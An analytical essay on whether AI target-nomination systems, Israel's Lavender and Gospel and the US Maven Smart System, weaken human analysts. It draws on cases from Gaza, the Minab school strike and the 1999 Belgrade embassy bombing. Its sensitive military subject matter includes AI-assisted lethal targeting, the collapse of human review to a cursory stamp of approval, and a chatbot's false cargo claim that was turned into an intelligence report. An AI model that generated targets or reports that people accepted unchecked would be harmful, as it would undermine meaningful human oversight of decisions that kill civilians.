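The low figure is a reason to doubt that the old way of working kept every analyst in practice. If 25 analysts built 50 targets a year between them, each built two. They would have got much of their practice from refreshing old targets or from other intelligence work, so they might have been rustier at building targets than the target bank's rules suggest.

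### What the checkers had to do

+972 Magazine's Lavender investigation draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. They say that the checks on Lavender's choices changed over the first weeks. B., one of the officers, recalls that they at first made sure the machine "didn't get confused". Staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its choices by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. Because of that result, about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had chosen someone.

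After that, the sources say, the only check required was whether a suspected junior militant was a man, because the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women. B. says he could usually tell from the voice whether the target was a man. He says he spent 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens a day, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

Dwoskin's sources describe more varied practices. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre at the start of the war, and many of them had to vet nominations from Gospel and Lavender.

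| Account | Time per nomination | What the checker had to establish |
|---|---|---|
| +972 Magazine: B. for the time, several sources for the check | 20 seconds | That the person was male |
| Dwoskin: analysts vetting Gospel and Lavender nominations | Three minutes to five hours | Not stated |
| Dwoskin: two people | Not stated | One piece of human-derived intelligence supporting Lavender, where the rule had been two |
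| Dwoskin: one other person | Not stated | At certain times, only that the person was male |
| Dwoskin: one soldier | Not stated | Nothing, in some cases in the Gaza division |
| IDF: its own rules | Not stated | That the suggestion has a valid basis, after independent examination |

These accounts may all be accurate, but for different targets, times and places. Another of +972 Magazine's sources argued that a senior commander was worth an officer's time but a junior militant was not, so five hours might be normal for a commander and 20 seconds for a junior militant.

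The short check exercises almost none of the abilities needed to build or refute a target. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, all of whom pass the check because they are male. Other sources mention police officers, civil defence workers, and residents who shared a name and nickname with a militant, most of whom would presumably pass as well. The check does refute a nomination when the voice is a woman's, but recognising that takes no tradecraft or area knowledge.

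An analyst with five hours could reread the original calls, look for a second source and consider who else might be using the phone, and doing so would be decent practice at refuting targets. Three minutes is about enough to confirm that the evidence on the screen exists. Which end of the range was more common matters more for analysts' skill than the range itself, but Dwoskin doesn't report it.

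The 90 per cent figure deserves some scepticism because it depends on how well the people who checked the sample could recognise errors. If 20 per cent of the names were wrong and the checkers recognised only half of those, they would have reported 90 per cent accuracy. The figure also applies only to the threshold score officers were using at the time. B. says that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that when they defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine nominated civil defence workers and police. Names with lower scores were probably wrong more often, and nobody has reported a second sample.

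The timeline is uncertain. One officer told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks in. Yuval Abraham, who reported the story, later said in +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that the male-only check lasted "many, many months". He also said that he normally wants at least three sources, and often four or five, for a claim that rests on testimony alone. That is a sensible standard for establishing that the check existed, but sources who agree on that can still disagree about how long it lasted.

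The Israeli military (IDF) denies that its analysts simply approve what the machine suggests. It says that a trained human analyst must independently examine the basis for a suggestion, and any other relevant sources, before identifying a target, and that an authorised intelligence officer must then approve it. It also says that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error. Like the American doctrine on target development, this account describes what the rules require. The IDF gives no figures for how long an examination takes or how many suggestions analysts reject, so outsiders cannot tell how closely practice followed the rules.

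Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the military accurately describes what it designed the tools to do, while the officers describe how their units used them after 7 October. He points out that the air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and doubts that anyone could have reviewed targets properly at that pace. But many of those targets were probably already in the target bank, so the rate of strikes doesn't show how quickly analysts had vetted them. In a reply to the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objects to relying on unnamed sources and adds that not every target needs a lawyer's review. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that nobody can fully assess the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders.

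### Lost skill, looser rules or haste

An analyst may approve a bad target because she can't refute it, or because her orders or her workload don't let her try. The testimony from Gaza mostly supports the second explanation.

The standard for checking targets changed too abruptly for skill decay to be the cause. According to Dwoskin's two sources, the military began requiring one piece of human-derived intelligence instead of two at the outset of the war. One person told her that the military "cut the work in half" at the beginning, which he thought acceptable in a war, and then sometimes cut all of it.

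Officers were also under pressure to produce targets, and B. says that superiors shouted at them to bring more. But by his figures, a lack of time alone doesn't explain the 20 seconds. Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take about 17 minutes. Even with only two hours a day for this stage, B. could have spent more than two minutes on each target. He seems to have stopped after 20 seconds because the protocol required nothing more, although other duties may have filled the rest of his day.

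The best evidence that some skill survived is that the officers knew how the system went wrong. B. could suggest an innocent explanation, that the man holding the phone was the militant's brother. Other officers knew that civil defence workers could resemble militants in the data. One said the protocol was to go ahead without being sure, because "statistically it's fine". These officers had apparently considered innocent explanations, such as the irrigation merchant, and had permission to bomb the target anyway.

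B. says he trusted the statistics more than he trusted a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been wrong, but he had compared the machine with the available humans and had a reason for his choice, so automation bias doesn't quite describe it either.

David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, said in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things are going wrong, it is because people have the wrong rules, not because the machines are malfunctioning. He spoke before Dwoskin's account of the linguists appeared and considered only the rules and the machines, but a unit could have good rules and a working machine and still lack people who know what *batikh* means.

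The claim that the unit cut its Arabic specialists is some evidence of organisational loss. Dwoskin's soldier also mentions colleagues in the Gaza division who were poorly trained in using the technology and attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. They may never have learned to develop targets, but we don't know whether anyone had meant them to. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, an article about the Targeting Directorate, suggests that military intelligence had never rehearsed a full war against Hamas, even in mock drills. A shortage of trained people in October 2023 might therefore reflect poor planning as much as any effect of the software.

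The officers' careers make it harder to draw conclusions about skill decay. The army called up B. and another of +972 Magazine's sources just after 7 October, so they were probably reservists. If they had become worse at building targets, years of civilian life could explain it as well as using Lavender could. If the male-only check lasted just a few weeks, that was too short to undo years of experience.

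By April 2024, +972 Magazine's sources were saying that the army no longer mass-generated junior targets. If analysts went back to slower checks as standards rose again and found them difficult, that would suggest they had lost skill, but no published testimony describes this.

### What October 7 can show about analysts

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and took about 250 hostage. Two former senior commanders told Dwoskin that an intense focus on AI was a significant reason Israel was caught by surprise. They said Unit 8200 had put too much weight on technological findings and made it difficult for analysts to warn senior commanders. *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) repeats a related charge that officials made in the Washington Post, that Israel's electronic spies had forgotten how to do basic intelligence functions.

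The failure to anticipate the attack was a failure of warning, which involves recognising that an enemy is about to act and persuading somebody to respond. An organisation can be bad at warning but good at target development. Still, both require language skills, area knowledge and the habit of testing rival explanations, so the failure could be indirect evidence about skills that targeting analysts need.

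The intelligence failure before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is weak evidence of lost skill, because many junior analysts were right. Weeks before the attack, Unit 8200 produced a report on a Hamas exercise, describing raids on a mock outpost and a plan to take 200 to 250 hostages. Harding writes that junior officials say they flagged it to senior officers, who ignored them. Military sources say instead that the unit failed to draw clear conclusions and never sent the report to the highest ranks. IDA, an American defence research institute, concludes that many working-level analysts and border sentries judged the threat correctly and reported it, but their superiors didn't listen.

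We can learn more about tradecraft from the night before the attack. Hamas activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards and moved its rockets suspiciously, among other signs. According to the military inquiry that Ynetnews describes, officials found a plausible explanation for each of five warnings, mainly that similar things had happened before. The danger in the mill example was that nobody would think of an innocent explanation, but here officials thought of plenty and believed them. They needed to ask what would look different if Hamas were preparing to attack, and then check. Southern Command did plan to increase aerial surveillance, but not until the following day.

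The inquiry also found that working remotely over encrypted systems had led intelligence centres to act more as intermediaries than as proactive analysts. This seems similar to the change that critics of machine nomination worry about, although the cause here was how people communicated. The investigators blamed a rigid mindset, the lack of a structured assessment and too much concern for protecting sources.

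Other explanations for the 7 October failure don't involve software. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* attributes it mainly to the leaders' belief that Hamas was content to govern Gaza. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, traces part of the problem to the decline of the "Other Opinion" unit, which military intelligence set up after the surprise attack of 1973 to challenge its own assessments. By 2023 the unit had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander, and had lost its relevance. Bar attributes this decline to a return to consensus, though it also looks like an organisation losing its ability to refute. The 1973 attack is a reason for caution about blaming AI, since Israel failed in a similar way then without it.

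Yehoshua, in *October 7 was not an accident—it was a disease*, reports a speech that Sariel gave to some 600 commanders in early 2025. Sariel said that he had failed and asked for forgiveness. But he argued that the military had seen Hamas activate the SIM cards and could have deterred the attack that night by moving tanks to the border and launching drones. He said the deeper fault was that the military did not see Hamas as an army, and so allowed it to remain minutes from Israeli communities.

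Sariel has an obvious interest in spreading the blame beyond his unit. The anonymous former commanders may have interests too, since some leaders lost their posts in his reorganisation, and readers can't tell whether Dwoskin's sources include any of them. His account and theirs could also both be true, since a unit might discourage warnings while generals fail to act on the ones that reach them. Nobody has shown how much difference the reorganisation made, and October 7 does not prove that machine nomination had ruined Israeli analysts.

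### The order to teach Arabic and Islamic studies

In 2025 the head of the Intelligence Directorate, Shlomi Binder, ordered new training for all its personnel, including technical staff. The military confirmed the order in JNS's *IDF overhauls Arabic, Islamic training after Oct. 7 failures*. By the end of 2026, everyone in the directorate is supposed to have studied Islamic culture, and half are supposed to have received Arabic training. Research staff must become proficient in Arabic during basic training, and future commanders are eventually meant to be fluent.

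The order also revives Tel-M, a section that promoted Arabic and Middle Eastern studies in Israeli schools, and places it under Unit 8200. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military had closed Tel-M six years earlier because of budget cuts, and the teaching of Arabic then dropped significantly. The closure, in about 2019, came before Sariel took command, so at least some of the loss of young Arabic speakers resulted from budget cuts rather than his reorganisation.

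New courses will cover the Iraqi and Houthi dialects. Intelligence staff have struggled to follow Houthi conversations, in part because the speakers often chew qat, a mild narcotic leaf that makes their speech less clear. Army Radio linked a failed attempt to kill the Houthi military chief to his attendance at a gathering where people chewed it. These gaps in area knowledge directly affect targeting. Analysts may never have known these dialects well, and the need for them is growing, so the gaps look more like knowledge that was never acquired than skill that was lost.

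A senior intelligence officer conceded to Army Radio that "we have not been good enough in the fields of culture, language and Islam", and said that study could instil "doubt and deep observation". Doubt is much of what an analyst needs to refute a target. The requirement that half the directorate study Arabic also suggests that its commander does not believe software can replace most linguists.

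But the officer didn't say that staff had once been better, or that software had made them worse. The order covers the whole directorate and followed a failure of warning, so it isn't an admission that targeting analysts in particular had lost their skill. It also doesn't reverse the automation of language work. The Guardian's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (2025) revealed that same year that Unit 8200 had trained a language model to understand spoken Arabic from intercepted calls and messages.

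Yariv Inbar, a veteran of the directorate, doubts that the training will help. In Ynetnews' *Examining the failures of Israel’s intelligence on October 7*, he writes that the "sterile" knowledge staff acquire is dangerous because they come to think they understand the enemy. He would prefer to recruit people who already know the culture and teach them intelligence. His objection doesn't settle whether language training works, but it does show why the order's targets are a poor measure of success, since half the directorate's staff could take an Arabic course without any of them becoming able to recognise the old mill.

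No results have appeared so far. *Learning from mistakes* (Riemer, 2025) comes closest to a study of new analysts. Riemer interviewed graduates of the first basic intelligence analysis course after the attack and found them still motivated but burdened by responsibility and a terrible fear of failure, which could lead to paralysis or alarmism. He did not measure their skill. Alarmism leads analysts to raise more warnings and paralysis leads them to raise fewer, but neither necessarily makes them worse at telling real threats from false ones.

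Ynetnews reported in 2026 that the directorate had doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and that its officials now stress humility and constant questioning. The article gives no results for the language order. Senior officials said that far fewer recruits were volunteering and each soldier had more tasks to master, and they warned that professionalism could eventually decline. Such a decline would make it even harder for researchers to tell how the software affected these analysts' skills.

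## US accounts of Maven and smaller targeting cells

Most of the Israeli testimony comes from people who checked nominations, while the public accounts of the American system come largely from people who built it, bought it or studied how the military adopted it. The American accounts therefore describe the software well but include much less about the analysts. The main exception is an unreleased Pentagon inquiry into a strike on an Iranian school. Officials have described parts of the inquiry to journalists.

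### What Maven changes in an analyst's day

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to military users. Its best-known product is Maven Smart System, a software platform whose main contractor is the data analytics company Palantir. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It draws on unpublished Palantir documents and on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

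Before Maven, an analyst might work across several systems that could not exchange data, and compare printouts from terminals in different places. Maven puts the feeds on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources to it by 2024. Computer vision models search satellite images and drone video, a yellow box appears around each possible target, and the analyst reviews the label. A user can then select the target, compare the weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the platform. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a report for the Georgetown research centre CSET, describes the same digital workflow running from intelligence analysts to the people who choose targets, then to firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage.

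How much skill this replaces depends on the target. If the yellow box surrounds a tank, the analyst can see how the enemy uses the target by looking at it, so checking the label is most of the job. If the box surrounds a lorry in a walled yard, she can learn from the label that a lorry is there, but not what the yard is for.

The newer parts of Maven do more than labelling. They include large language models, and until recently the only one was Anthropic's Claude. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until 2025, told Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. Our analyst was looking for such a pattern when she compared four months of deliveries with four months of launches. But Batir was describing what the models can do, and we don't know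 how many analysts leave such comparisons to them.

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It infers this from the fact that the design lets people validate Maven's labels, but gives no error rates for the labels or for the people checking them. The Israeli accounts give reason to be wary of that inference, because the human checks they describe range from 20 seconds to five hours.

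Any effect Maven has on its users will reach many people. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Many of them presumably never develop a target. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote that Maven would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

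### Twenty people against two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven and staffing comes from Probasco's report. Using Maven, the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from Operation Iraqi Freedom, which began with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with a cell of roughly 20 people. The Iraq cell, widely thought to be the most efficient in American history, had more than 2,000 staff.

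Probasco and her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The interviewees knew the system well, but many had spent years making it work. The report is about how the military developed Maven, and Probasco says the details of its use are not appropriate to publish. So readers cannot tell whether the two cells matched on speed, number of targets or accuracy.

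The modern result also comes from exercises, a series called Scarlet Dragon that starts with simulations and works up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Mistakes are much easier to count in an exercise than in a war because the organisers can know exactly what every target is, but the published comparison includes no count of mistakes. We also don't know whether the exercises contained anything like the merchant's yard.

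The comparison is also between two cells about twenty years apart, rather than one cell before and after it adopted the software. No one has said that the army cut 1,980 targeting staff. "Time-critical" refers to fleeting targets, so the slower work of establishing what a building is for may have happened elsewhere in both cases.

The two figures may not count the same groups of people. The 20 people in the exercise relied on many others outside the cell. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, had helped develop the system. Other people built the satellite feeds and the databases, and in a war other agencies would vet the ambiguous targets. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Iraq figure includes everyone who gathered and moved data for the cell, and that 300 people outside the modern cell now do the equivalent work. The reduction would then be from 2,000 to 320, or about sixfold,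 which is still impressive but far less than a hundredfold.

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 doesn't show whether the smaller cell lost skill, because that depends on what the extra people in Iraq were doing. If most of them copied coordinates from one system to another, a force that manages without them loses very little. If 50 of them knew which building residents call the old mill, a cell without them has lost that knowledge, unless those 50 now sit in another office that the cell can telephone.

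Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. If a cell of 20 made all of them, each person would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. That is more time than B. spent on each target Lavender nominated, but too little to order morning imagery and wait for it. The army rightly counts dismissals as decisions, since counting only approvals would reward analysts for approving, but a person can dismiss a target in 72 seconds without refuting it.

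In one story from Scarlet Dragon, soldiers did exercise judgment. They noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. They had presumably learned to read such images before they had the software's help, and it is less clear that a recruit who had only ever seen images with the boxes already drawn would notice what the software was missing. The soldiers' skill in this story was recognising objects, which a comparison of human and machine recognition rates would also measure. A unit could score very well on that comparison without knowing what the buildings were for.

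### The case that Maven gives analysts time to think

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, makes the best argument that analysts' skills are not eroding. In a March 2026 interview that CSIS quotes, he said people had spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and "like 3 percent" analysing it.

If the 3 per cent figure is right, past analysts spent only 72 minutes of a 40-hour week on analysis, so they had little practice for the software to erode. If Maven cut the time spent gathering data by a tenth, an analyst with the same number of targets would gain almost four hours a week, which would more than quadruple her time for analysis. If it halved that time, she would have over 20 hours a week for analysis, about 17 times as much as before. She could then test several innocent explanations against every nomination and still get more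 practice at it than her predecessors did.

Machines also often searched imagery that no analyst would otherwise have examined, and that use could not have eroded analysts' skill. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded video around the clock, and some of it was never watched. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

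I think this argument is strong against the idea of a golden age when everyone built targets by hand all day. It has two weak points, and the first is the number. Cukor was recalling how the work felt, and "like 3 percent" sounds like a rough estimate rather than a measurement. He also started the project whose value the number illustrates.

The second is that gathering data and learning from it are hard to separate. Our analyst knew what "the old mill" meant because she had read three years of reporting from one town, and a time sheet would probably have recorded most of that reading as gathering. If a fifth of Cukor's 97 per cent was such reading, it took nearly eight hours a week, more than six times as long as the official analysis. Software that removed all the gathering would then remove most of her practice too. So the argument depends on which parts of the 97 per cent the software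 takes over. Analysts benefit if it moves files between eight systems for them, but they may be worse off if it also reads the raw calls.

### Where the saved time went

Even if all of the gathering was drudgery, automating it benefits the analyst's skill only if she keeps the time saved. The published figures mostly measure targets rather than hours. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) repeats an estimate from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that the military used to process fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000.

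We can combine this with Cukor's figure to get a very rough estimate, assuming that the same number of analysts work the same hours and that the software has eliminated the gathering.

| Targets a day | Total time per target, compared with before | Most time left for analysis, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | The same |
| 1,000 | 10% | About 3.3 times as much |
| 5,000 | 2% | About two-thirds as much |

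At 1,000 targets a day, analysts could still give each target more thought than they used to, but at 5,000 they would give each one less, even under these generous assumptions. So the effect again depends on how many targets commanders ask for.

In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Steckler puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, which is a small fraction of 5,000. On most days, then, the speed of the software probably did not limit the time for each target. Analysts may have had time to check targets carefully, but no published account gives the time they spent on a typical one.

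Vetting would have been hard to fit in. A single vetting team working at the routine pace of 20 candidates in ten working days would need 6,500 working days, or about 26 years, to vet 13,000 targets. Several teams could share the work, analysts had surely developed many of the targets before the war, and clearly identifiable military equipment can skip vetting. Still, software that finds targets faster does not make the other agencies answer faster. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief says of intelligence work generally that an analyst may receive a machine's correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate and for someone to validate the sources. A commander in a hurry will be tempted to skip those steps.

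A former senior military official who worked on deploying AI in combat gives some support to the view that saved time turns into more targets. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, published in March 2026, he says that in every conflict the prepared target list runs down after about two weeks and commanders start demanding new targets. This matches what the Israeli officers say about their own target bank. By his account, the demand existed before Maven, which made it possible to meet more of it.

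Another detail from the inquiry into the school strike complicates Cukor's argument. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. The work included judging how the targets fitted the operation's objectives, so at least some of the time saved had been used for thinking rather than gathering data.

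### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its report. The best account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It draws on anonymous officials directly involved in the inquiry and more than two dozen other people.

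The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and American intelligence had identified the site as military years before. By 2017, commercial satellite images showed new walls and entrances separating the school from the base. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

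Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military on the first day, and the Guard's navy was high on their list. The Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for that day. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials don't know why they expected this, and Palantir says it is not responsible for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence.

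People most likely developed the target in the Minab school strike by hand, perhaps accurately at the time, and the software later moved an old record to the top of a list. The strike is therefore probably not a case of machine nomination going wrong. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in the Stanford Daily, Gupta (2026) cites a former senior defence official who told the Washington Post that the site had likely been on American target lists for years, and who cautioned against assuming that Maven nominated it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* likewise finds nothing in the reporting to show that an AI system chose the school by itself.

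The evidence about skill is mixed. In 2019, at least, an analyst could see that the site had changed. That analyst may not have refuted the target, since someone could notice a new wall without concluding that the building was a school. But the organisation had much of the knowledge it needed and lost it between two computer systems, which could happen even with excellent analysts.

We know less about the people who checked the target in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite imagery that was about seven years old and did not show the school. This is a little odd, because seven years before the strike was early 2019, and commercial images show the pitch and the painted walls by 2018. Perhaps the imagery was somewhat older than seven years, or too coarse to show the markings, or perhaps it showed signs of a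 school and nobody recognised them. If the imagery was older, the checkers failed to ask for a newer image. If they missed signs that were visible, that would be the first real evidence from this war of weak imagery skills.

Some staff in the Minab case seem to have wrongly trusted Maven to give a warning that never came. Automation bias usually concerns something the machine has displayed, so this kind of reliance is slightly unusual. An analyst used to refreshing old targets would check the date on the image first, and people who work mainly with finished records may lose that habit. Alternatively, the staff may have known to check the date but had only several minutes for the whole list. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blame the compressed timetable, among other things, but don't say how experienced the checkers were or whether any of them had ever built a target.

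Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work says the functions have already caught some anomalies. They could well save lives, but they also make the staff's mistaken belief partly true, which gives future checkers more reason to leave the dates to the software.

The one clear organisational loss in the account resulted from a decision by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, not from software. He dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, whose work includes mapping the civilians around a target. People with direct knowledge say that headcount across several of these teams fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly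 because commanders had decided not to involve them. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine. The officials are unsure whether it would have raised questions about the site, though a team that maps civilians seems more likely than most to notice a school. These figures do not cover the analysts who develop targets, whose numbers and training would be more informative here.

The full report might show who looked at the record, which image they looked at, and for how long, but it may not appear soon. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers want to wait until after the elections at the earliest, although officials say the investigation has been almost finished for months. Bills in both houses of Congress seek to force its release. The Jerusalem Post, relaying CNN, reports that the military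 delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike.

### A false report that somebody caught

A second case from the same war ended better. CNN reported in September 2026 that an analyst in US special operations had used an AI chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Thorne's retelling in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*, the chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the analyst used AI again to turn that claim into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when an official looked more closely and found the mistake. Toyo Keizai's Japanese account, *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた*, adds that the official was seeking further corroboration and found the error minutes before the operation was due to start.

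This was a boarding, not an air strike, but the skills are similar. The analyst failed to build a sound case, and somebody further along the chain could still refute it. We would hope to find that ability in a force where some people have stopped doing the work themselves. But the refutation came with minutes to spare, and CNN's sources say such errors are not uncommon across the intelligence agencies.

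We can't conclude that chatbots eroded the analyst's skill, because the analyst may have been badly trained, rushed, or able to do the work but unwilling to do it that day. The case does show how AI can hide a lack of skill. Reviewers could sometimes tell from the writing in a badly reasoned report that its author lacked skill. If software writes every report in the house style, reviewers lose that clue and have to go back to the sources.

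### What the American warnings rest on

Several people with Pentagon experience warn that AI will weaken its users' judgment. They support this with some observation and a lot of argument by analogy.

Defense One finds "scant evidence" that the Pentagon is trying to maintain its AI users' skills, or even monitoring how the tools affect them. The former senior official quoted earlier says that, given the urgency of deployment, "maybe that hasn't been put in place". This evidence is tentative, and a programme could exist out of public view. But if nobody is monitoring the users, the Pentagon can judge no better than its critics whether those skills are holding up.

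He also guesses that the AI companies have only one or two people, if any, on site to help the day-to-day users. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. Analysts catch a tool's mistakes more easily if they know what those mistakes tend to look like, and it seems that even the supplier couldn't have told them. Palantir has a larger presence, with former senior officers working at Central Command's headquarters, but their job is to keep the software running.

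As evidence of harm, Defense One cites experiments in which users of language models accepted wrong answers or became more confident without becoming more accurate. None of the experiments tested targeting analysts.

Just Security's *AI’s Hidden National Security Cost* follows the same pattern. Its author, a deputy assistant secretary of defence from 2021 to 2024, describes days of up to thirteen meetings and reading the briefing papers while walking between them. This is good evidence that the job demands quick and clear thinking, but not that anyone's thinking got worse. For that, the article relies on studies of office workers, people writing with AI help, and doctors. The author infers that national security staff will suffer similar losses because they use similar skills and tools.

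This may turn out to be right, but the analogy fits some parts of Maven better than others. Asking a language model what an armed group intends is quite like the office work in those studies, while checking yellow boxes on drone video is more like reading medical scans. Neither comparison covers area knowledge very well, because relying on a chatbot for a month does not make someone forget what they learned about a town over three years.

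Probasco, whose report made the 20-person cell famous, was one of the people who did most to publicise Maven's efficiency, and she has since written about the risks. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) announces her Foreign Affairs essay of the same title, published in August, on how the growing use of AI could affect military decision-making and human judgment.

The army already holds exercises where it could look for an answer. The Scarlet Dragon exercises followed a 90-day development cycle, so each one quickly showed whether the latest software worked. General Erik Kurilla, who championed the project at the 18th Airborne and later led Central Command, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. That is a sensible way to judge a system, but it measures soldiers and software together, so the results could keep improving for years even if the soldiers' own skill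 declined.

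## Targeting skill lost or missing before machine nomination

The US Air Force let its targeting specialty decline long before Project Maven began in 2017, so if American analysts turn out to be poor at building or refuting targets, Maven is not necessarily the cause. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed an embassy after several rounds of review failed to catch that it was the wrong building. No software had proposed the target. Failures like these give some idea of how well people did the work unaided, which we need to know before we can judge whether AI has made them worse.

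### The wrong building in Belgrade

Around midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five GPS-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff. The intended target, about 300 metres away, was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which had a role in military procurement.

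The American government gave two long explanations. Pickering, the US under secretary of state, set out the findings for the Chinese government in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999). CIA director George Tenet gave Congress a similar account in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The Chinese Foreign Ministry disputes the American explanation in *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) and points out that the embassy had unmistakable symbols. If the strike was deliberate, it is no evidence about targeting skill. But Pickering and Tenet describe a string of blunders by their own side, which makes their version more believable.

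The CIA began considering the directorate as a target in March. The agency had a street address for it, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombers needed exact coordinates. In mid-April an intelligence officer consulted two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of them showed the directorate, and none showed the embassy in the right place, since it had moved about four miles across the city in 1996.

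So the officer estimated the position using land navigation techniques that the US military teaches for finding distant or inaccessible points. The maps labelled two hotels and the Serbian Socialist Party headquarters, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to the boulevard and assumed that the street numbers were the same at both ends of each line.

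This method works only if parallel streets share one numbering sequence, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. Pickering said that a number of these assumptions were wrong. Even when they hold, the method gives only an approximate location. That may be good enough for a foot patrol, which can read the sign on the door, but a GPS-guided bomb goes to the coordinates it has.

### Why the reviews missed it

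Three meetings at the CIA reviewed the nomination, and nobody at any of them explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. The package that went to the military contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at European Command and the Joint Staff took it as settled. They did carry out several other checks:

| What reviewers checked | Why they missed the error |
|---|---|
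| Whether the directorate was worth attacking | It was, wherever it stood |
| Whether the coordinates matched a database | Mapping analysts had put the same location into the database |
| Whether protected places stood nearby | The databases listed the embassy at its old address |
| Whether satellite images showed anything sensitive | No flags, seals or other markings were visible from above |

The coordinate check was circular, because it could show that somebody had copied the numbers correctly but not that the numbers were right. Checking several databases for the embassy didn't help much, because staff had not compiled them independently and the old address appeared in all of them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two databases each have the wrong address for one embassy in 20. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same embassy only once in 400. If one is a copy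 of the other, both will be wrong once in 20, and the second check adds nothing.

Tenet told Congress that the mistake would not have happened if the databases had shown the embassy's new location. That is probably true, but only because the wrong building happened to be one the military protects. If the officer's lines had led to an insurance office, even a perfect no-strike list would not have caught the error. Catching it would have required a reviewer who could rebuild the target, or at least its location, by going back to the street address and working out independently where number 2 was.

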